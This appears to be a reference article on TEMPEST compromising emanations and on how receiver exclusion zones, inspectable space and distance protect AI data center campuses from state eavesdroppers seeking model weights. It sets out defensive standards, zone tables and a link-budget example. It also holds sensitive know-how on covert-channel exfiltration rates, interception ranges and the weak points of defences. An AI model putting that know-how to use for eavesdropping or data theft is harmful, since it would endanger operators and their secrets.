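# Controlled perimeters and receiver exclusion zones around large AI campuses

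## What leaks from a computer hall, and why distance is a defence

A receiver exclusion zone is the area around a computing site that the operator controls and watches closely enough to stop outsiders from setting up equipment to pick up signals from the computers. The US Army first recommended such zones around its cipher machines in the 1940s. They matter again because companies now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on large rural campuses, which often include a belt of open land, and a foreign intelligence service might want what those campuses hold.

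Every computer gives off energy as it runs. Switching currents in chips and cables produce weak radio waves and magnetic fields. Fans and power supplies make sound, status lights flicker, and changes in the workload disturb the voltage on the power line. These signals are called emanations, and an emanation is compromising if someone who intercepts it could recover the data the machine is processing. The United States and NATO call the study and control of compromising emanations TEMPEST.

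*TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, begins during the Second World War with a Bell Labs researcher testing a mixer, the device that enciphered teletypewriter messages for the Army and Navy. Each time the mixer advanced a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and he could read the plain text of the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, so Bell engineers tried it on a Signal Corps cipher office in Varick Street, New York. From a building opposite, some 80 feet (24 metres) away, they recorded the office's signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

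In the age of electromechanical machines, the NSA put the reach of such emissions at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and at a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden, still gives a mile as the reach of a well-aimed antenna where there is little interference. Jaikaran and Benson also caution that it is unclear to what extent published demonstrations apply to real interception.

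### Accidental leaks and covert channels

Nobody had altered the mixer at Bell Labs to produce the spikes, so the eavesdropper could pick up only what it happened to radiate. Side-channel attacks on chips work the same way today. The attacker measures a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use to infer a secret such as an encryption key. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich judge that current AI hardware probably has poor defences against such attacks. Outside researchers cannot easily check this because the chip designs are secret.

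In a covert channel, malicious software or hardware already inside the system deliberately uses an emanation to send data to a receiver outside. The attacker must first get something into the machine, through a tampered component, a corrupted update or an insider, which is a difficult extra step. But the attacker then knows what kind of signal to expect, and the sender can repeat it. A covert channel may therefore require a longer stand-off distance (the shortest distance from the protected equipment to a place where an outsider could put a receiver) than accidental leaks do.

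MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers the physical routes out of a data center:

- electromagnetic waves through the air, including light, and light in hidden optical fibre
- sound in air, and vibration in racks and floors
- sound and electrical signals in cooling water
- electrical signals on power lines
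- a person carrying a device in or out

MIRI regards this list as complete but concedes that this is a strong claim. The survey concerns treaty verification, where foreign inspectors would be guarding against the data center's owner, but the physics is the same when the owner is the defender.

Covert channels matter most where an air gap has closed the easier routes. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. Jaikaran and Benson point out that ordinary cyberattacks succeed so often that attackers need emanations only in unusual circumstances. A well-kept air gap is one such circumstance because it removes the network path. Hardware, software and data still have to enter the building, though, and malicious code can enter with them.

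### What a state might want, and how fast it could leave

The main target is a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training that store what the model has learned. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. IAPS values the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labour. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger motive: a model that can automate AI research could speed up all later progress, so rival states have reason to acquire it or to keep others from having it. The paper also counts research software and model outputs as targets.

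Model weights often take up about a terabyte, and covert channels tend to be slow. MIRI calculates that a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. A terabyte would take about 50 years at that rate, but about three months at one megabit per second, which is short enough for an intelligence service to wait.

Small secrets can leak quickly even at 5 kilobits per second. A 256-bit encryption key takes a twentieth of a second, and a megabyte of source code takes under half an hour. To someone who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights, the key may be worth as much as the weights themselves. A perimeter that limits a receiver to a low data rate can therefore protect the weights without protecting the key.

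### The campus

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* compares the power needs of each gigawatt-scale cluster to the output of several nuclear plants. High-voltage lines bring the power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage for distribution around the site. Most of the power goes to the data halls, long buildings filled with rows of server cabinets called racks. In an AI data center, the servers hold accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training and running models. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, which pumps and pipes carry out of the halls to chillers, fans or cooling towers in the open air. Backup generators usually stand nearby.

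A fence surrounds all or most of the campus, and the property line may lie well beyond it. The stand-off distance depends on where the sensitive racks are and how close an outsider can get, whether in a neighbour's field, on a public road or in a delivery lorry inside the gate, so neither line settles it. The power lines, pipes and cables that cross the boundary need separate attention, because a signal fades far less with distance along a conductor than through the air. According to NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency read plain text from the Bell encryption mixer in 1951 about a quarter of a mile down its signal line.

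### Four ways to stop reception

Engineers measure attenuation, the loss of signal strength, in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the power before and the power after. A wall that lets through a thousandth of the power weakens the signal by 30 dB. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver that moves from 10 metres away to 1 kilometre away, a hundred times as far, collects a ten-thousandth of the power, a loss of 40 dB. Losses in decibels add up, so the wall and the extra distance together weaken the signal by 70 dB, to one ten-millionth of its power.

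A defender can weaken the signal at its source. Bell Labs tried this by redesigning a mixer with shielding and with filters that strip unwanted signals from power and signal lines. The engineers had to encase the machine almost completely, so it overheated and technicians could hardly reach the parts. The Signal Corps rejected it. Heat and repair access are also daily concerns for operators of dense AI racks. Encryption helps too, as Jaikaran and Benson note, because an eavesdropper who picks up encrypted data gets only ciphertext. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to stay encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator. That still leaves the accelerator's own emanations, because the chip ordinarily has to work on unencrypted numbers.

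Shielding puts a conducting barrier around the equipment, the room or the building. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures designed to NSA specification 94-106 attenuated radio frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz by about 100 dB. To get the same reduction from distance alone, a receiver 10 metres away would have to be moved to 1,000 kilometres under the inverse-square law. However, doors, cable openings and poor upkeep can weaken a shield, and each shielded enclosure adds cost.

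Masking hides the signal among others. An early US rule let signals-intelligence sites meet the requirement by running at least ten teletypewriters at once. Jaikaran and Benson think that cloud data centers already get some masking because so many machines run side by side. This is plausible for accidental leaks, but such masking protects less against a covert channel, whose sender has some freedom to choose a signal that stands out from the background. MIRI proposes jamming inside a metal enclosure, with noise that the attacker cannot predict.

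The remaining defence is to keep receivers away, and its early history is not reassuring. After rejecting the redesigned mixer, the Signal Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. Taken literally, that is a radius of 50 feet, less than the 80 feet from which Bell's engineers had just read the Army's traffic. The later rule for signals-intelligence sites raised the figure to 200 feet in all directions, for stations that neither ran the ten machines nor obtained a waiver. That number was "quite arbitrary", according to NSA's history. Officials chose the largest zone they thought most stations could maintain. They knew that interception from beyond it would be very difficult with the instruments of the day, but they had no hard evidence that it was impractical.

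Even a zone of the right size is useful only if someone inspects it. In 1962 a US officer in Japan searched the 200 feet around his small cipher office, as required. He found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street, perhaps 100 feet away, with wires running through the wall. By the next day it was gone. The hospital belonged to the Japanese government, so the zone included a building that the officer did not control. The official concept of inspectable space addresses this problem by defining the space as the area around equipment in which interception is impractical, or in which the defender can lawfully find and remove a receiver.

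Distance requires no changes to an AI campus's chips or racks and adds no heat. It weakens radio, sound and light, including signals that nobody has thought to test for. It does little against signals on conductors, and it works only as long as the defender's estimate of the best possible receiver remains correct.

### What current AI security documents ask for

Specialists in AI security take emanations seriously. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists them among the ways to attack an AI developer, alongside wiretaps and digital access to air-gapped networks. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It means protection that could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

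The most detailed attempt to turn that level into requirements is a draft standard (version 0.1, March 2026) that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation.

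The design puts all sensitive systems on an air-gapped network inside Red Zones, hardened areas built to the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Red Zones need radio shielding, soundproofing, power conditioning to prevent analysis of the power line, and only wired equipment. Systems that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks that meet the 94-106 specification. The design also physically limits the bandwidth out of areas that hold weights, so that the weights cannot leave even if other measures fail. A covert channel through the air would bypass that limiter, which is one reason the shielding matters.

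Distance plays almost no part in this scheme. Perimeter fencing and controlled surroundings are optional layers of "Security in Depth", meant to raise the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches a Red Zone. Planners are asked to consider these layers when they choose a site and lay out its buildings, but the scheme sets no stand-off distance.

The SL5 Task Force has not settled which TEMPEST zone classification should apply to Red Zones, or whether shielded racks need the full 94-106 figure for attenuation or something less. In TEMPEST practice, a facility zone rates how much distance or building attenuation separates equipment from a possible receiver. If a later version of the standard adopts such ratings, an operator with a wide and well-watched site might earn credit for the land and build less shielding. A working copy of the standard's website (SL5 Task Force, 2026), updated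 on June 4, 2026, is still numbered 0.1 and lists both questions as open.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It finds that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. One example is SP 800-53, the US government catalogue of security controls on which Thiergart and colleagues build their draft. Its control for emissions security refers the reader to national policies that depend on the security category or classification of the information, and a private company's weights normally have no classification. Jaikaran and Benson are less concerned, noting that data centers already stand at a distance and have hardened buildings. But they give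 no distances, and a building that is hard to enter may still let radio waves through.

Work on newer guidance has so far concentrated on the computers. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, with strict partitioning and data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the site perimeter, the buildings, and the power and cooling systems as parts of a complete security plan but leaves them to a separate initiative. At a July workshop, NIST (2026) held a separate breakout session on facility construction, power and physical security.

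## Inspectable space: the official idea of a zone without receivers

The SL5 Task Force is still considering TEMPEST zone ratings for its Red Zones. These ratings depend on the older idea of inspectable space, an area where the US government is willing to assume that nobody is running a receiver.

### The definition and its parts

The current wording appears in NIST's online glossary entry *inspectable space* and comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets rules for systems holding national secrets. It defines inspectable space as the "three dimensional space surrounding equipment that processes classified and/or sensitive information" where either "TEMPEST exploitation is not considered practical" or "legal authority to identify and remove a potential TEMPEST exploitation exists". Exploitation here means intercepting compromising emanations and recovering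 data from them.

*Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (U.S. Air Force, 2001) explains each part of the definition to the staff who decide how to protect classified systems on Air Force bases. "Three-dimensional" means above and below as well as around, so the floor above a computer room and the air over the roof both matter.

To judge what is practical, the Air Force asks its staff to imagine managing a spy. The spy knows signal testing and analysis, has three to five years of experience, and carries expensive equipment such as receivers and recorders, none of it specially built. A manager would be extremely unlikely to risk such a person on a military base. The manager might take that risk if the information were vital and there were no other way to get it, but the spy would have to come very close to the target equipment. Staff may sometimes also count exposed places outside the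 base as inspectable space, because a spy who fears discovery would avoid them.

The Air Force expects the space to deter a technical attack through the risk of discovery, not to prevent one. That reasoning is strongest against a person who has to stay with the receiver and weaker against a passive receiver left hidden, because the agent is exposed only while placing and collecting it. The Air Force also imagines a spy with much less money than the billion-dollar operation that Thiergart and colleagues plan against, which could pay for purpose-built receivers and afford to lose some.

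The legal condition is easiest to meet in the United States, where the government can search for and remove a receiver on any of its bases. Abroad, its powers depend on the host country, and some bases contain areas that American staff may not enter freely. Under an Air Force rule, such an area counts as inspectable space if the host asks for less than an hour's notice, but not if it asks for more. Delay matters because a spy can use it to remove the evidence, as someone did with the antenna at the Japanese hospital.

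Earlier versions of the definition were looser about removal. *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the committee's predecessor, NSTISSC, required authority to "identify and/or remove" a receiver, and the Air Force's version used "or". The current text uses "and". The drafters may not have meant much by the change. Under a literal reading, though, a defender who can find a device but needs someone else's permission to remove it no longer meets the legal condition.

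On an Air Force base, the local security office draws the boundary of the inspectable space on a map. It considers how many guards there are and when they work, as well as patrols, alarms, warning signs, control of nearby parking, and who has the authority to remove people. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a specially qualified government employee, then checks the map. If the space later changes size, staff must redo every review of the systems inside it. A company that sells a parcel of its campus or leases a hall to a tenant would face the same task.

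### Inspectable space and its neighbours

Several similar terms appear in the same documents. The U.S. Department of Defense's *RED/BLACK Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987), a handbook the department declared still valid in 2000, defines controlled space and controlled access areas. NSTISSC defined the two kinds of zone.

| Term | Meaning | Example on an AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable space | Interception is impractical, or the defender can lawfully find and remove a receiver | Guarded company land that staff can search at short notice |
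| Controlled space | The defender restricts outsiders' access, escorts them or watches them continuously | A visitor car park under constant camera watch |
| Controlled access area | A whole building or site under direct physical control, with more tightly controlled areas inside | A data hall with guarded entrances and locked inner rooms |
| Equipment zone | How far a device's compromising emanations are expected to be usable | A rating that belongs to the server, wherever it stands |
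| Facility zone | How much protection distance or the building gives the equipment | A rating that belongs to the hall and its surroundings |

Controlled space concerns what people can do, while inspectable space concerns whether a receiver could operate there. The two often overlap, but an area can be one without being the other. A visitor car park under constant camera watch is controlled space, but if guards have no right to look inside the cars, a receiver could sit in one all day. An open field across the road may be outside the company's control and still count as inspectable space if anyone setting up equipment there would be obvious.

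The two zone ratings work together like a machine's noise rating and the distance to the nearest neighbour. The equipment zone is the area in which someone might intercept the device's emissions. The defender wants all of that area to lie within the inspectable space.

### The zone table

NSTISSC put this comparison into a table in its 1995 guidance, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95. The table applies to "RED" equipment, which handles unencrypted national secrets. "BLACK" equipment handles only encrypted or unclassified data.

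The rows rank equipment by how strongly it radiates, using the three limits in a laboratory standard, NSTISSC's *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92* (1992). Level I is the strictest limit, so Level I equipment radiates the least. The columns give the facility zone, or the inspectable space if nobody has measured the building.

| Equipment | Facility Zone A: under 20 m | Facility Zone B: 20 to 100 m | Facility Zone C: over 100 m |
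|---|---|---|---|
| Level I (Zone A) | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Level II (Zone B) | Hazard warning | No warning | No warning |
| Level III (Zone C) and all other RED equipment | Hazard warning | Hazard warning | No warning |

Suppose the nearest place an outsider could put a receiver is 60 metres from a room of Level III machines. The room falls in the middle column, and NSTISSC warns that the installation may create TEMPEST hazards. At 150 metres, the warning no longer applies. If the distance is under 8 metres, or the facility shares a wall with space the defender cannot inspect, even Level I equipment may need extra precautions.

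Installation rules apply even when a cell in the table has no warning. For example, installers should keep 50 centimetres between Level I equipment in a Zone A facility and any pipe or other stray conductor that leaves the inspectable space. Staff also use judgement when applying the table. In its version, the Air Force tells staff facing a hazard warning to ask the technical authority for actual test results. Staff may also drop a listed countermeasure without a formal waiver if they explain why it is unnecessary.

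The distance in the table does not have to be open ground. NSTISSC allowed a better rating based on a building's measured attenuation, and the Air Force allowed a concrete floor or ceiling to raise the rating by a full zone in that direction.

### Why ordinary servers need more than 100 metres

An ordinary commercial server has no TEMPEST countermeasures, and usually nobody has tested it for compromising emanations. NSTISSC therefore put it in the bottom row, with "all other RED equipment". The Air Force gives that row an expected range of 20 to 100 metres, so only the last column is clearly wide enough.

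However, the Air Force's main table has no row for Zone D, NSTISSC's fourth equipment rating, which covers devices that radiate more than the Level III limit allows. The Air Force manual lists Zone D only in a separate table on keeping radio transmitters away from sensitive equipment, with a range of "over 100 meters". An untested server might belong in Zone C, where emanations fade within 100 metres, or in Zone D, where they reach farther, and the bottom row of the main table does not distinguish between the two.

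The last column has no upper limit either. A server room 101 metres from the nearest outsider gets the same rating as one 2 kilometres away, although a Zone D device might be safe only at 2 kilometres. "More than 100 metres" is therefore the minimum for untested equipment, and an operator has to test the equipment to find out whether that distance is enough.

Some commercial products perform better than the bottom row suggests. NSA's *Zoned Equipment* describes a list of commercial products that the agency rated Zone B or C after testing them against part of the laboratory standard. A listing means that one production unit passed, and NSA does not treat it as certification. Testing a sample server this way would be a cheap first step for an AI company, but it would not reveal a later change of supplier or a tampered unit.

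### The German and NATO zones

NATO's test standard, SDIP-27, has Levels A, B and C. *What are the three levels of TEMPEST testing?* (Shepard, 2025) matches these to the American Levels I, II and III. NATO does not appear to publish its zone distances. The nearest official source is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany, a NATO member, which publicly describes a national model.

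BSI's *The National Zoning Model of Emission Security* starts from the signal strength that an attacker could receive at the edge of the controlled area. As in the American scheme, a distance can stand for open land or for an equivalent loss in the building, but BSI gives real credit only to metal and treats concrete and masonry as minor obstacles. The zones, set out in BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, extend ten times as far as the American ones:

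| Distance or equivalent | Least strict device class for SECRET | Least strict device class for CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Over 8 m, up to 20 m (Zone 0) | Level A | Zone 1 |
| Over 20 m, up to 100 m (Zone 1) | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Over 100 m, up to 1,000 m (Zone 2) | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| Over 1,000 m (Zone 3) | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

According to BSI, many unmodified commercial devices meet the "Zone 3" class. So at CONFIDENTIAL, Germany allows such a device beyond 100 metres, much as NSTISSC does. At SECRET, it requires more than 1,000 metres or the same loss from shielding. BSI calls such sites rare and gives a bunker and a shielded enclosure as examples. Few government offices have a kilometre of land on every side, but under the zone model a rural campus that did would meet the requirement through distance alone.

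Germany also requires every individual device, whatever its class, to pass an emission test before it handles classified data. The manufacturer usually runs the test. The same rule would be a heavy burden for an AI hall, which can hold tens of thousands of accelerators and where operators constantly replace failed parts.

BSI's *Division of buildings and properties into zones* sets the boundary of the zone at the fence, or at the building's outer walls if there is no fence. It requires the classified user to have sole control of the cables, ducts and pipes throughout the controlled area, because emanations can couple onto them. A user who shares a building and cannot meet this condition must switch to Level A equipment or put the machines in a shielded, filtered enclosure. An AI company renting one hall on a developer's campus could be in the same position if the developer ran the power and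 cooling for every tenant.

### What the TEMPEST checklist asks

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which may be a room or a whole building. An applicant fills in the *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence so that a specialist can judge the emanation risk.

On the form, the applicant first states whether the SCIF is on a military base, in another government-controlled area, or on a campus "solely controlled by your company with a 24 hour guard force". If so, the applicant gives the distance in metres from the building to the nearest boundary, then the distances to the north, south, east and west. If not, the applicant gives the distance to the nearest edge of the inspectable space.

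The applicant must also map any area within 100 metres that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control and that SCIF staff cannot readily enter. Other questions cover metal pipes, ducts and cables that leave the SCIF, and whether the power comes from a host nation or from a generator under US control. The form does not specify a passing value for any distance.

Four compass readings suit a compact building near the middle of a square plot, but they could mislead on a long, irregular campus, where the nearest public road may lie to the north-east. The separate question about the nearest boundary covers that case if the applicant measures from the right building, which on a campus with a dozen data halls is the hall closest to the fence.

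In April 2012, editors removed the references to "inspectable space" from this form at the request of a TEMPEST Advisory Group, according to the change log in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2017). The log includes no reason for the removal. The change log in the 2020 *Technical Specifications* repeats the entry and lists no reversal. Yet ODNI's undated form still includes one reference, misspelled as "inspect able space". The form probably dates from after the 2012 revision, because it has none of the wording about "Red-SCI" information or mobile phones that the revision deleted. If so, one reference either survived the revision or was added back later.

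The 2012 edit changed a form but left the definition in force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the current building criteria for such facilities, uses the term for the boundary that unprotected cables must not carry secrets across. The department based those criteria on version 1.5.1 of the center's *Technical Specifications*, issued in 2021.

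### A private campus with guards

An AI company's campus has guards, fences and cameras, but the company cannot search a neighbour's barn or arrest a foreign agent on a public road. Officials still give some credit for security on private land. ODNI's form groups a company campus with military bases, as long as the company alone controls it and guards it around the clock. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center accepts a contractor's compound with a dedicated response force of US persons, or a fenced compound with controlled gates, as "security in depth". With an official's approval, these protections can change the construction requirements for a SCIF. But the center gives this credit for detecting intruders before they break into the SCIF, and a person with a receiver may never need to go inside.

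The company probably meets the legal condition within its property line, because a landowner can ordinarily search its own ground and remove an unauthorized device. The definition does not require the authority to belong to a government. The Air Force wrote about government authority because it was writing for military bases.

Owning the land does not always give a company the right to enter everything on it. An electricity utility may own the substation, a tenant may lease a data hall, and a contractor may keep locked containers on the site for years. The one-hour rule is a useful test for each. If a lease requires a day's notice before the landlord enters, the leased hall is not inspectable space for anyone else on the campus, even if it is at the centre of the site. A company could solve much of this access problem by writing a right of immediate inspection into its leases and contracts.

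Beyond the property line, the company can rely only on the claim that interception is impractical. The Air Force's argument for that claim is weaker here than on a base, because it depends on a hypothetical spy manager who fears losing a trained officer to military police. Someone whom private guards find in a field beside a campus may face only questions, unless the guards can quickly bring in police who recognise the equipment. A rural setting makes strangers stand out, but it also leaves large areas where nobody passes for days.

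Only a government employee can be a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, so a company with no classified work has nobody with official standing to approve its map of inspectable space. Under the Defense Department's criteria, SCIFs on military bases in the United States normally need only to separate RED and BLACK equipment, while some facilities off base may need more after a specialist's review. An AI company can use the concept of inspectable space in its own planning, but the result would be its own risk estimate, with no official rating.

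### Old measurements and new racks

NSTISSC's method rates a building by how much its structure weakens radio signals in four test bands between 10 and 1,000 megahertz (MHz). Engineers compare the results with readings from two antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. In 1995, NSTISSC was writing for offices with fax machines, secure telephones and video recorders.

Accelerators now commonly run at clock rates above 1,000 MHz, and the links between them are faster still. Higher frequencies have shorter waves, which can pass through smaller gaps in a metal wall, so a building that performs well at 500 MHz may leak at 5,000 MHz. In 1995 NSTISSC described isolators that block unwanted signals on cables up to 10,000 MHz, so it already saw a need for protection above the zoning range. The 94-106 shielding specification also extends to 10,000 MHz. The zoning tests also miss low-frequency signals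 from the switching of many power supplies and the slower rise and fall of the computing load, and they don't cover sound or light.

The limits of the test bands matter most for a site whose rating relies on its walls. Distance across open land weakens a radio signal at every frequency, including those outside the test bands. A campus with 500 metres of open land therefore depends less on the old measurements than an office whose Zone C rating relies on a metal-clad wall.

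NSA's zoned equipment ratings fit AI halls less well because they come from testing one unit. A hall contains thousands of nearly identical machines, and a large training job can keep them synchronized. If 100 servers gave off the same signal with unrelated timing, their combined power would average 100 times that of one server. By the inverse-square law, the usable range in open air would grow tenfold, for example from 100 metres to a kilometre. In practice, the machines usually process different data, so their signals tend to obscure one another. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measurement, and testing a single server is not enough.

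Covert channels are a more serious gap. NSTISSC defined compromising emanations as "unintentional signals", and the laboratory tests measure what equipment emits by accident. Malicious software can make a server emit a stronger or more regular signal than it did in the laboratory, so a Zone C rating gives no assurance about a machine an attacker already controls.

The thresholds in the 1995 guidance can scale badly to large AI campuses. For example, facilities may skip filters on their power lines if the site's transformer stands within the inspectable space and carries an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A gigawatt campus draws roughly 10,000 times that, so it would easily qualify if its main transformers stood on land it could inspect. But a deliberate, slow change in the computing load could still show on the power line outside, so the exemption is not evidence that the campus's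 power lines are safe.

NSTISSC foresaw systems so large and complex that protecting each machine would be impossible or far too expensive. It suggested shielding the entire building in those cases and treating every cable and pipe that passes through the shield, but only after a thorough comparison of costs. On a rural campus, land could replace some of that shielding, but the 100-metre threshold is weak evidence of how much land is enough for a hall of modern racks.

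### What remains out of public view

NSA released the NSTISSC guidance with the zone table in 2000 after a freedom of information appeal. Many of the documents it draws on were classified in 1995. The national policy on compromising emanations (number 300) and the instruction on countermeasures for facilities (number 7000) were both Confidential, as were the standards for laboratory and field tests. The TEMPEST glossary was Secret. The procedures for zoning a building were unclassified but restricted to official use. A transcription of the 1992 laboratory standard has been online since 1999.

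The current editions of Policy 300 and Instruction 7000 date from 2004 and have since been amended. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department checklist dated June 17, 2026, still cites both by title, without a classification mark. Inspectors using the checklist consider TEMPEST at every site outside the continental United States and at selected sites inside it. The public checklist does not show how officials select those sites.

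The threat assessments also remain secret. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center directs technical authorities reviewing a SCIF to a classified NSA list of technical threats. Even linking a threat level to a particular SCIF's location is normally classified. An AI company can read the 20-metre and 100-metre thresholds, but without a government partner it cannot see what officials believe a foreign service could receive from beyond them.

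## How signal strength, noise and listening time set reception range

Officials keep secret how far away they think a foreign service could receive a signal, but the physics behind such an estimate is public. Radio engineers use a link budget, which adds up everything that strengthens or weakens a signal between source and receiver and compares the total with the noise. Kuhn used one in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) to propose unclassified emission limits for office computers, because the military limits were classified. Gabrielson notes in *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (2002) that surveys of secure sites seldom include a full link budget. He considers it a risk in itself to say that nobody could get close enough to receive a signal without being seen.

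### The steps of a link budget

Calculating reception range starts with the power the source radiates, which engineers state in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. A power of −30 dBm is one microwatt. According to the U.S. Air Force, how strongly a digital circuit radiates depends mainly on the size and speed of the voltage change when it switches.

The signal then spreads out. ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), a reference text from the International Telecommunication Union, gives the loss in empty space between two antennas that favour no direction:

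loss = 20 log₁₀(4πr/λ) dB

Here r is the distance and λ is the wavelength, both in the same unit. At 1 gigahertz (GHz) the wavelength is 30 centimetres, and the loss over 1 kilometre is 92.4 dB. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB to the loss, and increasing it tenfold adds 20 dB.

The formula's loss also grows with frequency, which can mislead a defender. The loss grows because the formula assumes a simple antenna that shrinks with the wavelength and so collects less power, not because high-frequency waves spread out faster in open space. A listener with room for a larger antenna can recover this loss. Kuhn estimates that doubling the frequency allows 5 to 6 dB more antenna gain in the same space, which nearly cancels the 6 dB of loss the formula adds.

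Walls and shields reduce the received signal by their attenuation. A directional antenna adds gain, measured in dBi, by collecting more signal from one direction than from others. Kuhn describes an antenna group with a gain of about 16 dBi that measures 1.3 metres across its longest side, small enough to fit behind a window or inside a vehicle.

What remains has to compete with noise. Heat alone produces −174 dBm of noise in every hertz of bandwidth at room temperature, by the formula in ITU's *Radio noise* (2021). A receiver that listens across a wider band collects more of it, and its own circuits add a few decibels, called the noise figure. Gabrielson, in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, puts good receivers within 6 dB of the thermal minimum. So for a bandwidth of B hertz and a noise figure of F:

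noise = −174 + 10 log₁₀(B) + F dBm

### A worked example at one kilometre

US rules limit radio emissions from computers and other Class A devices, the category for commercial and industrial equipment. Above 960 megahertz (MHz), the limit is 300 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres, according to eCFR's *Radiated emission limits*. That field strength corresponds to a radiated power of 0.3 microwatts, or about −35 dBm, by ITU's conversion formula.

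Suppose a source radiates exactly that much at 1 GHz, and a listener 1 kilometre away has a 10 dBi antenna, a 5 dB noise figure and a 1 kilohertz (kHz) bandwidth.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Radiated power | −35.2 dBm |
| Free-space loss over 1 km | −92.4 dB |
| Antenna gain | +10 dB |
| **Received signal** | **−117.6 dBm** |
| Thermal noise in 1 Hz | −174 dBm |
| Bandwidth of 1 kHz | +30 dB |
| Noise figure | +5 dB |
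| **Noise** | **−139 dBm** |

The signal is about 21 dB above the noise, or nearly 140 times as strong. A wall that weakens the signal by 20 dB leaves a margin of about 1 dB. With 100 dB of shielding, the signal is almost 79 dB below the noise.

A machine that meets the legal limits on radio emissions can be detectable a kilometre away because those limits are designed to protect broadcasting. Regulators based them on how much interference a nearby radio or television could tolerate, but an eavesdropper can choose a quiet frequency with no broadcast on it. Kuhn's proposed limit for secure equipment is 61 dB below the international limit for ordinary office equipment, which is equivalent to a thousandfold difference in distance. He concludes that, under ideal conditions, equipment that complies with the civil limit could emit pulses that a receiver picks up kilometres away.

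The example's assumptions favour the listener. The source radiates at the limit, all of its power carries useful data, and all of that power falls within the listener's narrow band. Nothing obstructs the signal, and other electrical equipment adds no noise. Real sources are usually weaker, though sometimes not by much. Kuhn reports peak powers of 10 to 240 nanowatts in eavesdropping demonstrations that produced clearly readable text, compared with 300 nanowatts in the example.

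Some of the simplifications favour the defender instead. A compliance test covers the machine as sold, without malicious software that makes it radiate more. The limit applies to each device, and a hall holds thousands of them. It also applies within a set measuring bandwidth, so a brief pulse spread across many frequencies can have much more total power. Kuhn calculates that the international limit permits pulses peaking at about half a milliwatt across a 50 MHz band, more than a thousand times the power in the example.

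### Rural sites are quieter for the listener too

Man-made noise comes from machinery, power lines, engines and electronics, and is lower in the countryside. In ITU's noise model, which covers 0.3 to 250 MHz, noise in a typical city is 9.6 dB higher than in a typical rural area at any given frequency. If this noise limits reception, a listener in the country can pick up the same signal from three times as far away as a listener in the city. Kuhn uses almost the same ratio, treating 30 metres at a quiet rural site as equal to 10 metres in a city.

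Rural radio noise may be even lower than the model predicts. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, measured less noise in rural Norway between 30 and 200 MHz than ITU's figures imply.

External noise matters less at higher frequencies. By 250 MHz, ITU's rural noise has fallen to about the level of thermal noise, so leaving it out of an example at 1 GHz changes little. But the noise around the fence of a gigawatt campus may be well above the rural average, because the substation, power lines and cooling machinery are all sources of the kind ITU lists.

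### From signal strength to data

A signal above the noise is useful only if it carries data fast enough. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. In the worked example, the maximum is about 7 kilobits per second.

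A sender with the same power can raise its maximum rate towards about 200 kilobits per second by spreading the signal over a wider band, even though each hertz then carries less power. Near that limit, extra bandwidth hardly helps, and only more received power will raise the rate. The maximum rate of such a link, which engineers call power-limited, is proportional to the received power, so in open air it falls with the square of the distance.

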